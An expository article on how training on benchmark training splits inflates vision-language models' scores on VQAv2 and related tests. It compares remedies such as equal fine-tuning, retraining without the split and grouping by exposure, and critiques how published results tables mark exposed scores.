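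Some of the models were classifiers, which chose from a fixed list of answers common in their training data. A classifier with VQAv2's answer list could score at most 43.6% on VizWiz because the right answer was so often missing from the list. To remove this limit, Agrawal and colleagues looked only at test questions whose answers were on the list. The scores usually improved, but a notable gap remained. The classifiers also scored at least 21.5 points below the maximum their lists allowed, so missing answers can't be the whole explanation.

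How often each answer occurs also affects scores. VQA-CP uses the same photographs and annotators as VQAv2 but rearranges the questions so that the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Agrawal and colleagues' models scored 21.8 to 25.6 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQAv2. For example, the best ALBEF model scored 72.1 on VQAv2 and 49.6 on VQA-CP.

The drop of more than 20 points reflects both the usual benefit of knowing the common answers, which is lost on VQA-CP, and the harm that knowledge does there. VQA-CP's training data point the model towards the wrong answers, so a model that relies on them does worse than one that never saw them. The drop therefore doesn't show that knowing the common answers adds more than 20 points to an ordinary VQAv2 score. CF-VQA, a model designed to rely less on common answers, lost only 9.9 points.

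Agrawal and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes. A ViLBERT trained on VQAv2 often answered "2" when the right answer in Visual Genome was "1". Another, trained on Visual Genome, tended to answer "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing for protection, even if the skateboarder wasn't wearing one. Both models had apparently learned the usual answers to such questions and made too little use of the picture.

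Question wording also seems to affect accuracy. VQAv2's questions about chairs mostly ask what someone is sitting on, while GQA's ask what kind of furniture is in the picture. When the right answer was "chair", a ViLBERT trained on VQAv2 got 48% right on VQAv2 and 38% on GQA. A ViLBERT trained on GQA, whose questions about dogs usually contain the word "animal", was 47 points less accurate on dogs on Visual Genome than on GQA. Visual Genome's questions are more like "What is on the leash?" The pictures also differ between datasets, so these comparisons suggest that wording matters but don't show how many points it accounts for.

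Strict marking accounts for part of the gap between models trained on a benchmark's own dataset and models trained on a different one. For a VQAv2 question about the colour of a plane, all the annotators answered "white". A model trained on Visual Genome answered "white and blue", which was also right but scored zero. When Agrawal and colleagues had people judge the answers, scores rose by up to 33.5 points. On most of the datasets, they rose more for models trained on a different dataset, because those models hadn't learned the annotators' phrasing. Human judging narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it.

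### How much of the gain is skill

Someone could argue that a model scores higher after training simply because it has become better, as people do with practice, so the score needs no correction. LLaVA's score on MME rose by almost 400 points after VQAv2 training, which is good evidence for this view because MME is a different test with its own questions.

Tiong and colleagues found a similar transfer to ScienceQA. After training on VQAv2, LLaVA's ScienceQA score rose from 46.8 to 57.6, MiniGPT-4's from 43.6 to 53.3 and mPLUG-Owl's from 43.4 to 58.1. ScienceQA is multiple choice, so these models must have learned something useful beyond VQAv2, not just how to write shorter answers. BLIP-2, the strongest model before this training, fell slightly, from 69.6 to 68.4.

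The MME gain is real and useful to anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer, but not all of it comes from better vision. Some of it may come from correcting the first LLaVA's habit of answering "yes" to yes/no questions. VQAv2 contains many of these questions, often in pairs with opposite answers, so training on it would have taught the model to say "no" more often. The next step in the ablation added another 126.8 points to the MME score without any new questions, just by asking for a single word or phrase. MM-Vet, which allows longer answers, rose by only 2.2 points when VQAv2 was added.

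Adding GQA later raised MME by only 19.2 points. A plausible explanation is that a model learns a lot about the task in general from its first large question-answering dataset, and mostly learns the specifics of each dataset after that. If so, the same gain on VQAv2 may be largely general improvement for a model that has never answered questions about pictures, but largely specific to VQAv2 for one that has trained on ten similar datasets.

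None of these experiments can measure how many points of a VQAv2 gain come from skill and how many come from knowing the dataset's questions and answers. Multiple choice removes most of the effect of format, but a model can still do better by knowing which answers are common. InstructBLIP, which picked the wrong options, had itself trained on VQAv2 and would tend to pick common answers, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

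A better experiment would train two copies of one model on the same number of short questions about the same photographs. One copy would get VQAv2's questions, and the other would get questions from annotators who had different instructions. Both would learn to answer briefly and would have the same chance to learn about the photographs. The difference in their VQAv2 scores would then be a fair estimate of how many points a model gains from learning patterns specific to VQAv2.

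### What to expect from newer models

The models in these experiments are old. Agrawal and colleagues note that theirs had learned from only millions of image-text pairs, and that language models trained on far more data cope better with unfamiliar tests. Studies of newer models address somewhat different questions. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that fine-tune a model on one perception task and test it on others, using 13 tasks and three open-weight models, including a Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters. Training on one task improved some of the others and harmed some. Both effects therefore also occur in models newer than those of 2023, but the results don't show how many points VQAv2's training split would add to a current model.

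BLIP-2 is probably the best guide among the older models, because it already gave short answers before training on the benchmarks. The training splits added 9.4 points on VQAv2, about 10.6 on OK-VQA and about 20 on OCR-VQA. LLaVA-1.5, which had also learned to answer briefly, gained 10.6 points on GQA. Current models follow instructions about answer length much better than MiniGPT-4 did, so a gain of 68 points would be very surprising. A gain of around ten points on VQAv2 or OK-VQA is more plausible, though a stronger model might have less left to learn.

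Anyone measuring how many points a training split adds to a current model's score should first check what the model was trained on. If it has already seen VQAv2's training questions, training on them again may add almost nothing, because its starting score already includes the gain. The result would wrongly suggest that the split adds few points.

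## Comparing models with unequal exposure on equal terms

One way to make a comparison fair is to train both models on the split before scoring them, since a model that has already seen the split gains little from training on it again. An evaluator can also retrain the exposed model without the split, compare it only with models that have had similar exposure, or give the unexposed model guidance on the expected answer format. Some of these methods take far more resources than others, and they don't all measure the same thing.

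### Training every model on the same data

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried the first remedy on language models. They use "training on the test task" to mean any training that draws on knowledge of how a benchmark tests models. This is broader than training-split exposure, since a model can practise multiple-choice questions without seeing any from the benchmark. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and look for a way to correct comparisons for it.

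They took 56 language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU, which has multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which has mathematical word problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports from about then on start to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so they fitted the regression

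*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c<sub>e</sub>*) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*.

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c<sub>e</sub>* is the point where scores start to rise above chance, *r* is the score from guessing and *ε* is noise. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The number of interest is *θ*, the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power.

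That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the difference was about half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. Models also moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU rankings, and one moved by 16.

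A model's date is only a rough guide to what its developers trained it on. A second experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues is more convincing because they knew exactly which models had extra training on the task data. They took older models and trained copies of them for one pass through that data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After they gave both groups the same further fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

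The first of the method's three practical requirements is to train both models long enough that an earlier head start stops mattering. On VQAv2, an evaluator could keep training both models and check whether the gap between their scores is still shrinking.

Second, the training data must suit the test. MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. Fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead on MMLU Pro from 3.6 points to only 2.4. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the test questions to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6.

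Third, each model needs suitable training settings. Several models got worse at the standard learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and needed a lower one. The training procedure matters for image tasks as well. Two teams' fine-tuned versions of BLIP-2 scored about ten points apart on VQAv2, so an evaluator who used a different procedure for each model could easily create a gap of that size.

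This takes far more computing power than ordinary testing. Fine-tuning the language models took about 10,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, compared with 400 hours for running the benchmarks. Fine-tuning also requires access to a model's parameters or a fine-tuning service from its developer, which rules out many closed models.

Suitable training data can be hard to find for some benchmarks. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the source. This is less of a problem for VQAv2, OK-VQA and OCR-VQA, which have their own training splits.

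Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question, then on the test questions themselves, with a reward for matching its own most frequent answer. Wang and Heckel found nearly the same scores on test questions left out of training, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain the gains. But because the method trains on test questions, nobody should release the adapted copy as an ordinary model. On VQAv2, the method might also reinforce a common wrong guess.

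### InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 after the same training

Dai and colleagues made this kind of comparison for images by fine-tuning both InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, the model InstructBLIP started from, on one dataset at a time.

| Language model | Dataset | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-XXL | OCR-VQA | 72.7 | 73.3 | 0.6 |
| FlanT5-XXL | OK-VQA | 54.7 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| FlanT5-XXL | ScienceQA | 89.5 | 90.7 | 1.2 |
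| Vicuna-7B | OCR-VQA | 69.1 | 72.8 | 3.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | OK-VQA | 59.3 | 62.1 | 2.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | ScienceQA | 77.3 | 79.5 | 2.2 |

InstructBLIP leads every time, but by a small margin. A table comparing it with the pretrained BLIP-2 would make its lead look much larger, since Tiong and colleagues measured only about 37 on OCR-VQA for that model.

Neither model had trained on ScienceQA before the fine-tuning, but InstructBLIP's lead on it still fell, from 6.1 points to 1.2 with FlanT5-XXL and from 6.7 to 2.2 with Vicuna-7B. Equal training can therefore also reduce an advantage from related datasets.

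The remaining differences are hard to interpret. InstructBLIP had already trained on OCR-VQA and OK-VQA during instruction tuning, so its total exposure to them was greater. Unlike BLIP-2's, its connector also takes the question as input. On OK-VQA, BLIP-2 with Vicuna-7B beat InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XXL by 3.8 points, so the choice of language model mattered more than either of these factors.

### Is a score after training the right thing to compare?

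Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend equal training by analogy with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare. They argue that evaluators can't reliably detect or forbid training on benchmark-like data, so they might as well give every model that training.

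Having the evaluator tune every model before testing may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* presents a mathematical model in which developers compete for rank. Under current practice, the competition has no stable outcome because some developer can always gain by changing strategy. With the evaluator's tuning, under mild conditions, there is exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

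The main objection is that equal training measures how well a model learns a task rather than its zero-shot ability, and the two can differ widely. MiniGPT-4 scored almost nothing on VQAv2 before Tiong and colleagues trained it, but afterward it was only 3.7 points behind BLIP-2. That small gap is useful to know for someone planning to fine-tune a model, but the released MiniGPT-4 would have been almost useless to anyone who needed short answers. A blind person who asks a phone app about a photograph depends on zero-shot ability, because nobody will fine-tune the model on that person's questions first.

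Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accept this distinction. They call what they measure "model potential" and still consider ordinary testing useful for judging a model that is ready to deploy. Their method works well for choosing a model to adapt, but it gives weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks.

Even extensive training doesn't always make models look alike. Wang and Heckel compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other teams had fine-tuned. In ordinary tests, the fine-tuned versions led by about 27 points on average, but this lead nearly disappeared under Wang and Heckel's method. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage.

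Equal training also can't correct for test-set leakage. A model that has memorized test answers will probably retain many of them after fine-tuning, and there is no fair way to give the other model the same advantage.

### Retraining without the split

An evaluator can find out how a model would have done on VQAv2 without VQAv2's training questions by repeating the training with that split left out and everything else unchanged. Liu and colleagues' version of LLaVA-1.5 from just before they added GQA is such a model for GQA. Its GQA score of 51.4 is the one to compare with the score of a model that had no GQA training.

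The evaluator has to remove everything made from the split, including reworded conversations and tasks in which the model writes the question. For VQAv2, the evaluator also has to decide whether to remove OK-VQA and GQA. If they stay, VQAv2 is a held-out dataset, but the model has still trained on short questions about everyday photographs. If they are removed too, VQAv2 is closer to a held-out task. Either choice is reasonable, but it needs to be reported with the score.

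Replacing the missing examples with the same number from an unrelated visual dataset would keep the size of the training set from affecting the result.

This remedy is feasible for a model like LLaVA-1.5, whose data are public. InstructBLIP's instruction tuning took up to a day and a half on 16 A100 GPUs, or at most 576 GPU-hours. Many university groups could manage that, though repeating the run to measure chance variation multiplies the computing time. The remedy would be much harder to apply to Qwen-VL. VQAv2 entered its training in the second stage, so an evaluator would need a checkpoint from before that stage and all the data used afterwards, some of which Bai and colleagues didn't itemise.

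Even a successful retraining produces a new model. Its score is evidence about the developers' training recipe, but it can't replace the score of the model that people download.

### Comparing only models with like exposure

The easiest remedy is to group existing scores by whether the model was trained on the benchmark's training split, and compare only within each group. On VQAv2, the pretrained BLIP-2 belongs with IDEFICS and Flamingo, while LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL belong in the other group. This takes no computing power and works for closed models if their developers have disclosed enough about the training data.

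Models within a group are never perfectly equal. Li and colleagues also trained their fine-tuned BLIP-2 on VQAv2's validation split and specialised it for a single benchmark, so it needs a note even when compared only with other exposed models. Models whose exposure is unknown don't belong in either group.

Sorting also gives no way to compare IDEFICS with LLaVA-1.5. The gain from VQAv2's training split varies far too much from model to model for any single correction to be safe. For example, BLIP-2, which appears on both sides, gained 17.2 points from fine-tuning. Adding 17.2 to IDEFICS's score would give 77.2, almost level with LLaVA-1.5, but IDEFICS's own gain could be quite different.

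### Helping with the form of the answer

Much of an exposed model's advantage can come from having learned how the annotators phrase their answers. An evaluator can reduce this part of the advantage without any training by asking for a single word or phrase, putting worked examples in the prompt, or accepting answers that mean the same as the reference.

The best evidence on how much this can matter comes from language models, where most of the newer models' apparent advantage in knowledge was skill at multiple-choice tests. In ordinary MMLU tests, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried a "cloze" version, in which the model sees only the question and the evaluator picks the option the model rates most probable. The newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. The researchers also tested ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze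 format. Newer models had almost no lead in that format, but led by 11 to 12 points when the questions were made multiple choice.

Tiong and colleagues' multiple-choice version of VQAv2 works similarly. Before training, BLIP-2 led MiniGPT-4 by 62.8 points on written answers but by only 16.1 on this version. The remaining gap suggests that help with format wouldn't have made the two models equal.

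Worked examples made a smaller difference for IDEFICS. Putting 32 in its prompt reduced LLaVA-1.5's lead on VQAv2 from 18.5 points to 12.6. Examples can also reveal a few common answers, so they help with slightly more than format. Any score obtained with examples should be reported with the number used.

Accepting equivalent answers directly addresses the strict marking, although human judging narrowed the gap in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments without closing it. Human judging takes time, and the new scores can't be compared with published ones that used the official metric. The evaluator must re-mark every model under the same rule, including the exposed ones.

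These measures mainly remove the advantage in answer length and wording. An exposed model keeps most of what it has learned about common answers and how the questions work, along with any real improvement in reading images. Changing the format can also make a test harder. In *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (Nikitha SR, 2025), LLaVA-1.5's score on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, fell from 66.4 to 48.6 when the test was given in cloze form.

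### How large a gap has to be

Whichever remedy the evaluator uses, a small difference may be due to chance. Training involves random choices, such as the initial values of some parameters and the order of the examples. A number called the seed controls these choices, but two runs with the same seed can still differ because computations on graphics processors aren't perfectly repeatable.

SR measured both effects on 14 benchmarks by training LLaVA-1.5 five times with different seeds and five times with the same seed. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores for each set of runs. The last column is the larger of the two standard deviations multiplied by 2.8, which is roughly the gap that two single runs would exceed by chance only one time in 20.

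| Benchmark | Different seeds | Same seed | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| GQA | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| TextVQA | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| ScienceQA | 0.28 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| MM-Vet | 1.08 | 0.58 | 3.0 |
| VizWiz | 1.38 | 0.81 | 3.9 |

These thresholds are rough because five runs give only an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. They may also be too low for comparing models from different teams. SR averaged 79.16 on VQAv2 in the runs with different seeds and 78.29 in the runs with one seed. The standard deviations in the table are far too small to explain that 0.87-point difference, so something else about the training probably differed. On VQAv2, it is safer to treat a gap of less than one point between two teams' models as a tie.

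The variation between seeds also depends on what the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seeds changed the initial parameters but not the order of the training examples, so the reported variation is only a lower bound. For retraining experiments, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) sets the sensible minimum that a change in the data should make more difference than a change of seed.

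Repeating the training leaves out another source of chance, the choice of test questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for vision-language models, treats this as the main uncertainty in a score and warns against using seed variation to decide whether two models differ. For two models that each get a share *p* of *n* questions right, a cautious 95% margin for the difference is

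1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This margin is about 1.9 points on OK-VQA's 5,046 test questions, with scores around 55%, and about 0.3 on VQAv2's test-dev, with scores around 78%. The formula treats the models' mistakes as unrelated, but two models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so a paired bootstrap usually gives a narrower margin. It repeatedly draws questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the models on each draw. This requires a score for every question. VQAv2's test answers are hidden, so the evaluator would have to use the validation split and make sure that neither model had trained on it.

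*DLWM* (2026), a paper on multimodal reasoning, is a good example of reporting uncertainty across both seeds and questions. It gives VQAv2 scores of 75.97 for its method and 74.97 for an earlier one, each with a standard deviation of 0.15 over three seeds, and adds a paired bootstrap over the questions.

By these standards, InstructBLIP's 0.8-point lead on OK-VQA with FlanT5-XXL is too small to count. Its 2.8-point lead with Vicuna-7B is larger than the margin for the choice of questions, but Dai and colleagues report only one score for each model. SR didn't test OK-VQA or OCR-VQA, so it provides no seed threshold for either. LLaVA-1.5's 18.5-point lead over IDEFICS on VQAv2 far exceeds every threshold, but the comparison is still unfair, and more runs would only measure the effect of exposure more precisely.

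### Choosing a remedy

| What the reader wants to know | What to do |
|---|---|
| Which model will be best after fine-tuning on my data? | Train every model on the same data, ideally a sample of your own |
| How would this training recipe do without the benchmark's training questions? | Retrain without the split, and replace the missing data |
| Which of these published scores is better, if I can't train anything? | Compare only models with like exposure |
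| Is a model losing points only because of how it words its answers? | Ask for short answers, add worked examples or accept equivalent answers |
| Which released model will do better on an unfamiliar kind of question? | Test both on a dataset that was held out for both |

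## Marking exposed results in a comparison table

Readers who want to compare only models with similar exposure need a table that marks the exposed scores. Papers on vision-language models mark them in several ways, each of which can mislead.

### How published tables mark exposure

In the main results table for LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues mark individual scores with an asterisk to show that the model saw the benchmark's training images or annotations during training. LLaVA-1.5 and both Qwen-VL models have asterisks on VQAv2 and GQA, and the Qwen-VL models also have them on TextVQA, which tests whether a model can read text in photographs. IDEFICS and BLIP-2 have none. Marking scores individually makes sense because exposure depends on both the model and the benchmark.

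Bai and colleagues instead put their "(0-shot)" label above whole columns, though not above VQAv2, OK-VQA or GQA. One label can't fit every model in a column. Flamingo's 56.3 on VQAv2 has no zero-shot label, although Flamingo hadn't trained on that dataset. The VizWiz column is labelled "(0-shot)" but includes a score of 70.9 from the specialist model PaLI-X, and Liu and colleagues mark that score as exposed.

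Bai and colleagues' table for text-reading benchmarks has no zero-shot labels. Qwen-VL scores 75.7 on OCR-VQA, just above PaLI-X's 75.0. Both models were trained on OCR-VQA, but only the PaLI-X row mentions fine-tuning, so a reader could easily conclude that a general model had beaten a specialist without training on the benchmark.

Dai and colleagues leave InstructBLIP's held-in datasets, including VQAv2, OK-VQA and OCR-VQA, out of their zero-shot table, so readers can't mistake an exposed score for a zero-shot one. However, readers can't compare InstructBLIP with other exposed models on VQAv2 either. Later tables show only a dash for its VQAv2 score, which could also suggest that the model never trained on the dataset.

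In *LOVA3*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) combine column labels with asterisks. They trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 to answer questions, write them and check answers. Their caption describes VQAv2 and GQA as held-in and the other three benchmarks as held-out. These labels are correct for their own model, but GQA was held-out for InstructBLIP, whose GQA scores correctly have no asterisk. The smaller LOVA3 model's scores on all three held-out benchmarks also have asterisks. These look like typing errors, since its ScienceQA score of 57.8 appears later in the paper without an asterisk.

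The asterisk also can't show how much a model trained on a benchmark. LOVA3 and LLaVA-1.5 have the same mark on VQAv2, but LOVA3 used VQAv2's training questions for answering, for writing new question-answer pairs and for judging answers. It scored 80.3 on VQAv2 to LLaVA-1.5's 78.5. Its lead on VizWiz was larger, 53.6 to 50.0, so the extra training probably did more than fit the model to VQAv2.

Another option is to put zero-shot and supervised results in separate blocks. *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (Changpinyo et al., 2022) does this for a method that turns captions into training questions. Software picks possible answers from a caption, and a language model writes a question for each. The method keeps a question only if another model, given the caption alone, produces an answer close enough to the original. The zero-shot block lists models trained only on these generated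 questions, and the supervised block lists models also trained on the benchmark's human-written questions.

Separate blocks are easy to read, but they only work if each model has the same status on every benchmark in the table. Qwen-VL would belong in one block for VQAv2 and another for VizWiz.

Hugging Face's model card (documentation page) *idefics 80b* has a row of ticks and crosses showing whether each benchmark was in the data used to fine-tune IDEFICS into IDEFICS-instruct. The heading is negative ("Finetuning data does not contain the evaluation dataset"), so VizWiz has a tick and VQAv2 has a cross. A hurried reader could take the cross to mean "not trained on VQAv2", when it means the opposite. "Trained on this dataset?" would be a safer heading.

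The same card shows that an exposed score isn't always higher. Fine-tuning lowered the 80-billion-parameter model's VQAv2 score from 60.0 to 37.4 with no complete worked examples in the prompt, but raised it from 63.6 to 67.5 with four examples. A mark should therefore show what the model trained on, without implying that the score is too high.

### Qwen-VL and IDEFICS, with and without exposure

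A comparison in LLaVA-1.5's table shows why the marks matter. On VQAv2, Qwen-VL leads IDEFICS-80B by 78.8 to 60.0, but only Qwen-VL's score has an asterisk. On VizWiz, where neither score has one, Qwen-VL trails by 35.2 to 36.0.

If Qwen-VL were simply much better at understanding photographs, it should have kept some of its 18.8-point VQAv2 lead on VizWiz. Instead it trailed by 0.8 points, which is best read as a tie because sampling 8,000 test questions alone gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The lack of a lead on VizWiz suggests that much of the VQAv2 lead came from training on VQAv2 and similar datasets.

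However, VizWiz differs from VQAv2 in more than exposure. Many of its pictures are blurred, and some of its questions can't be answered from the picture. A model can do well on VQAv2's clear photographs and still do badly on VizWiz.

The prompts differed too. Bai and colleagues gave Qwen-VL only the question and the word "Answer:". Hugging Face's "0-shot" prompts for IDEFICS included two examples from the benchmark without their images, to indicate the expected format. On VizWiz, such examples could show the model that "unanswerable" is an acceptable answer. Liu and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to reply "Unanswerable" when it lacked information, which may explain part of its much higher score of 50.0.

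Hugging Face also used the validation sets of several benchmarks, including VQAv2 and VizWiz, to choose which IDEFICS checkpoint to release. This could favour IDEFICS slightly on both benchmarks, though it isn't training on the questions.

Results on other benchmarks make the comparison less clear. The table below combines scores from Liu and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Hugging Face. "Not listed" means the benchmark isn't among Qwen-VL's listed training datasets.

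| Benchmark | In Qwen-VL's training data? | Qwen-VL | IDEFICS-80B | Qwen-VL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | yes | 63.8 | 30.9 | +32.9 |
| VQAv2 | yes | 78.8 | 60.0 | +18.8 |
| OK-VQA | not listed | 58.6 | 45.2 | +13.4 |
| SEED-Bench, images | not listed | 62.3 | 53.2 | +9.1 |
| VizWiz | not listed | 35.2 | 36.0 | −0.8 |
| ScienceQA | not listed | 67.1 | 68.9 | −1.8 |
| MMBench, English | not listed | 38.2 | 54.5 | −16.3 |

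Qwen-VL's two largest leads are on the benchmarks it trained on, which fits the exposure explanation. But it also leads clearly on OK-VQA and SEED-Bench. Training on VQAv2 could account for much of the OK-VQA lead. SEED-Bench is a multiple-choice test, so its result is better evidence that Qwen-VL has some real advantage. Qwen-VL also used larger images than IDEFICS, with 448 pixels on each side instead of 224.

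MMBench shows the opposite pattern, but probably for a different reason. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 60.6 on it, 22.4 points more than Qwen-VL, so Qwen-VL seems to have scored poorly because of the test's format. The ScienceQA comparison also needs care, because Bai and colleagues used only the questions with images and Hugging Face may not have.

Exposure probably explains a large part of Qwen-VL's lead on VQAv2, but these scores can't show how many points.

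### IDEFICS had seen COCO photographs

The missing asterisk on IDEFICS's 60.0 is open to question, because the model trained on captions for photographs from COCO, the collection that VQAv2 uses. According to Hugging Face, the training data included PMD, a set of captioned images that contains COCO and Visual Genome. PMD supplied only 2.82% of the training text, but IDEFICS went through it three times.

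The card doesn't list the COCO splits. If they included the 2014 training images, IDEFICS had trained on VQAv2's training images, and its score should have an asterisk under Liu and colleagues' definition. The same applies to BLIP-2's score of 65.0, since BLIP-2 also trained on COCO images. Both scores can still count as zero-shot, because neither model had trained on VQAv2's questions.

Hugging Face warns that the COCO captioning scores of IDEFICS and Flamingo aren't directly comparable, because Flamingo's training data didn't explicitly include COCO. The warning could reasonably extend to VQAv2, which also uses COCO photographs and where IDEFICS leads by 3.7 points. However, IDEFICS trails Flamingo by 5.4 points on OK-VQA, which uses COCO photographs too, so having seen such photographs isn't decisive.

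### Images and questions need different marks

An asterisk for "images/annotations" covers both training on a benchmark's images and training on its annotations, which can have very different effects. In Liu and colleagues' ablation, adding descriptions of image regions, some of them from Visual Genome, the source of GQA's photographs, raised the GQA score by only 0.3 points. Later adding GQA's questions raised it by 10.6 points.

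Changpinyo and colleagues provide a second comparison, using one model design throughout:

| Training data | VQAv2 score |
|---|---|
| Questions made from web captions | 56.5 |
| Questions made from COCO captions | 60.0 |
| VQAv2's own questions | 68.8 |

The models in the second and third rows trained on the same photographs, but only the third also trained on VQAv2's questions. The second scored 3.5 points more than the model that used web images, and the third scored another 8.8 points more. The 3.5-point gain can't all come from familiar photographs, because COCO's captions are also cleaner. Changpinyo and colleagues judged 87.3% of a sample of the COCO-based questions to be valid, compared with 66.0% for the web-based ones.

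The model that used web captions scored slightly higher on OK-VQA (19.1 against 18.0), even though OK-VQA's photographs are from COCO. With a single mark, readers couldn't tell a model exposed only to the photographs from one trained on the questions.

Some models fall between exposed and unexposed. Changpinyo and colleagues' models choose from a list of 5,971 answers taken from the most common answers in the benchmarks' training sets, so even the "zero-shot" models had information about which answers were likely. Calling them exposed would be too strong because they hadn't trained on the benchmarks' questions, but a footnote about the answer list would help readers compare them with models that write answers freely.

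### Missing marks

Liu and colleagues leave LLaVA-1.5's TextVQA score of 58.2 unmarked. The model didn't train on TextVQA's questions, but it trained on 22,000 examples from TextCaps, a set of captioned photographs that contain text. Researchers generally understand TextCaps to use the same photographs as TextVQA, and comparing the image IDs would confirm this. If the photographs are the same, Liu and colleagues' definition requires an asterisk on this score too.

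InstructBLIP also trained on TextCaps, and Dai and colleagues list TextVQA as held-out. They chose their datasets so that no evaluation data would appear in training, which should rule out shared test images, but TextCaps and TextVQA may still share training images. If they do, the model was trained on images from TextVQA, though not on its questions, and TextVQA would not count as held-out under a strict definition.

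POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, has a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues call it held-out, but its photographs come from COCO, as do many in LOVA3's training data. Whether LOVA3 was trained on any of POPE's test photographs depends on which COCO splits POPE and the training data use.

Descriptions of the training data can also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues' table lists the "train paradigm" of BLIP-2 and IDEFICS-9B as "VQA", but neither model had trained on a question-answering dataset before these tests. The entry may mean only that the models answer questions rather than write them, but readers could take it as evidence of exposure. Liu and colleagues list one million fine-tuning samples for IDEFICS, but the scores beside that figure belong to the base model, which had no fine-tuning stage.

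### Rankings and averages

Authors often rank exposed and unexposed scores together in a column. In their caption, Liu and colleagues rank LLaVA-1.5 first on four of the five benchmarks and second on TextVQA. On VQAv2 and GQA, it would also be first among the exposed general-purpose models, so separate rankings would change little. On TextVQA, the only general-purpose model with a higher score is Qwen-VL, whose 63.8 has an asterisk. The best LLaVA-1.5 model, with 62.5, would be first among the unmarked scores. The combined ranking therefore understated LLaVA-1.5's standing on TextVQA, although the doubt about TextCaps remains.

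Bold type causes the same problem. Zhao and colleagues bold the best score for each benchmark, so on VQAv2 an exposed model appears to have beaten IDEFICS and BLIP-2 in a fair comparison. Changpinyo and colleagues handle this better in one of their tables, where they print supervised scores in grey and bold only the best zero-shot score.

An average can completely hide a model's exposure to a benchmark. Qwen-VL averages 57.0 across VQAv2 and VizWiz, while IDEFICS-80B averages 48.0. The nine-point lead comes entirely from VQAv2, which Qwen-VL trained on, and an asterisk beside the average would not show that.

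*OBELICS* contains a less obvious case. It gives an average of 56.5 for IDEFICS-9B and 55.8 for OpenFlamingo-9B, another open reproduction of Flamingo, using each model's best result on each task. The published scores reproduce these averages over seven tasks. Three of them use COCO photographs, which were explicitly in IDEFICS's training data but not in OpenFlamingo's:

| Tasks | IDEFICS-9B | OpenFlamingo-9B |
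|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, VQAv2 and OK-VQA | 69.1 | 65.7 |
| The other four | 47.1 | 48.4 |
| All seven | 56.5 | 55.8 |

IDEFICS-9B's overall lead therefore depends on the tasks with COCO photographs. Exposure to those photographs may not be the reason, because the two models score almost the same on COCO captioning (99.7 and 99.5) and IDEFICS's advantage is in question answering. Separate averages would at least let readers see this. Dai and colleagues do something similar in an ablation, giving the held-in average its own column.

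### Scores that change when people copy them

Most tables take their baseline scores from earlier papers, and marks can get lost along the way. Shikra, another model from 2023, is listed at 77.36 on VQAv2 with no mark in Bai and colleagues' table, but at 77.4 with an asterisk in Liu and colleagues'. Anyone who copies the unmarked score would have to find out about the exposure themselves.

The same mark can also mean different things in different papers. Zhao and colleagues copy Qwen-VL's 78.8 with its asterisk, but they use the asterisk for held-in datasets, while Liu and colleagues also use it for datasets whose images the model has seen.

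The scores themselves are no safer:

| Result | What different papers give |
|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with Vicuna-13B on GQA | 41.0 (Dai and colleagues), 32.3 (Bai and colleagues), 41.3 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| BLIP-2 with Vicuna-13B on VQAv2 | 65.0 (Liu and colleagues), 41.0 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Flamingo-9B on VizWiz, no worked examples | 28.8 (Dai and colleagues), 22.8 (*OBELICS*) |
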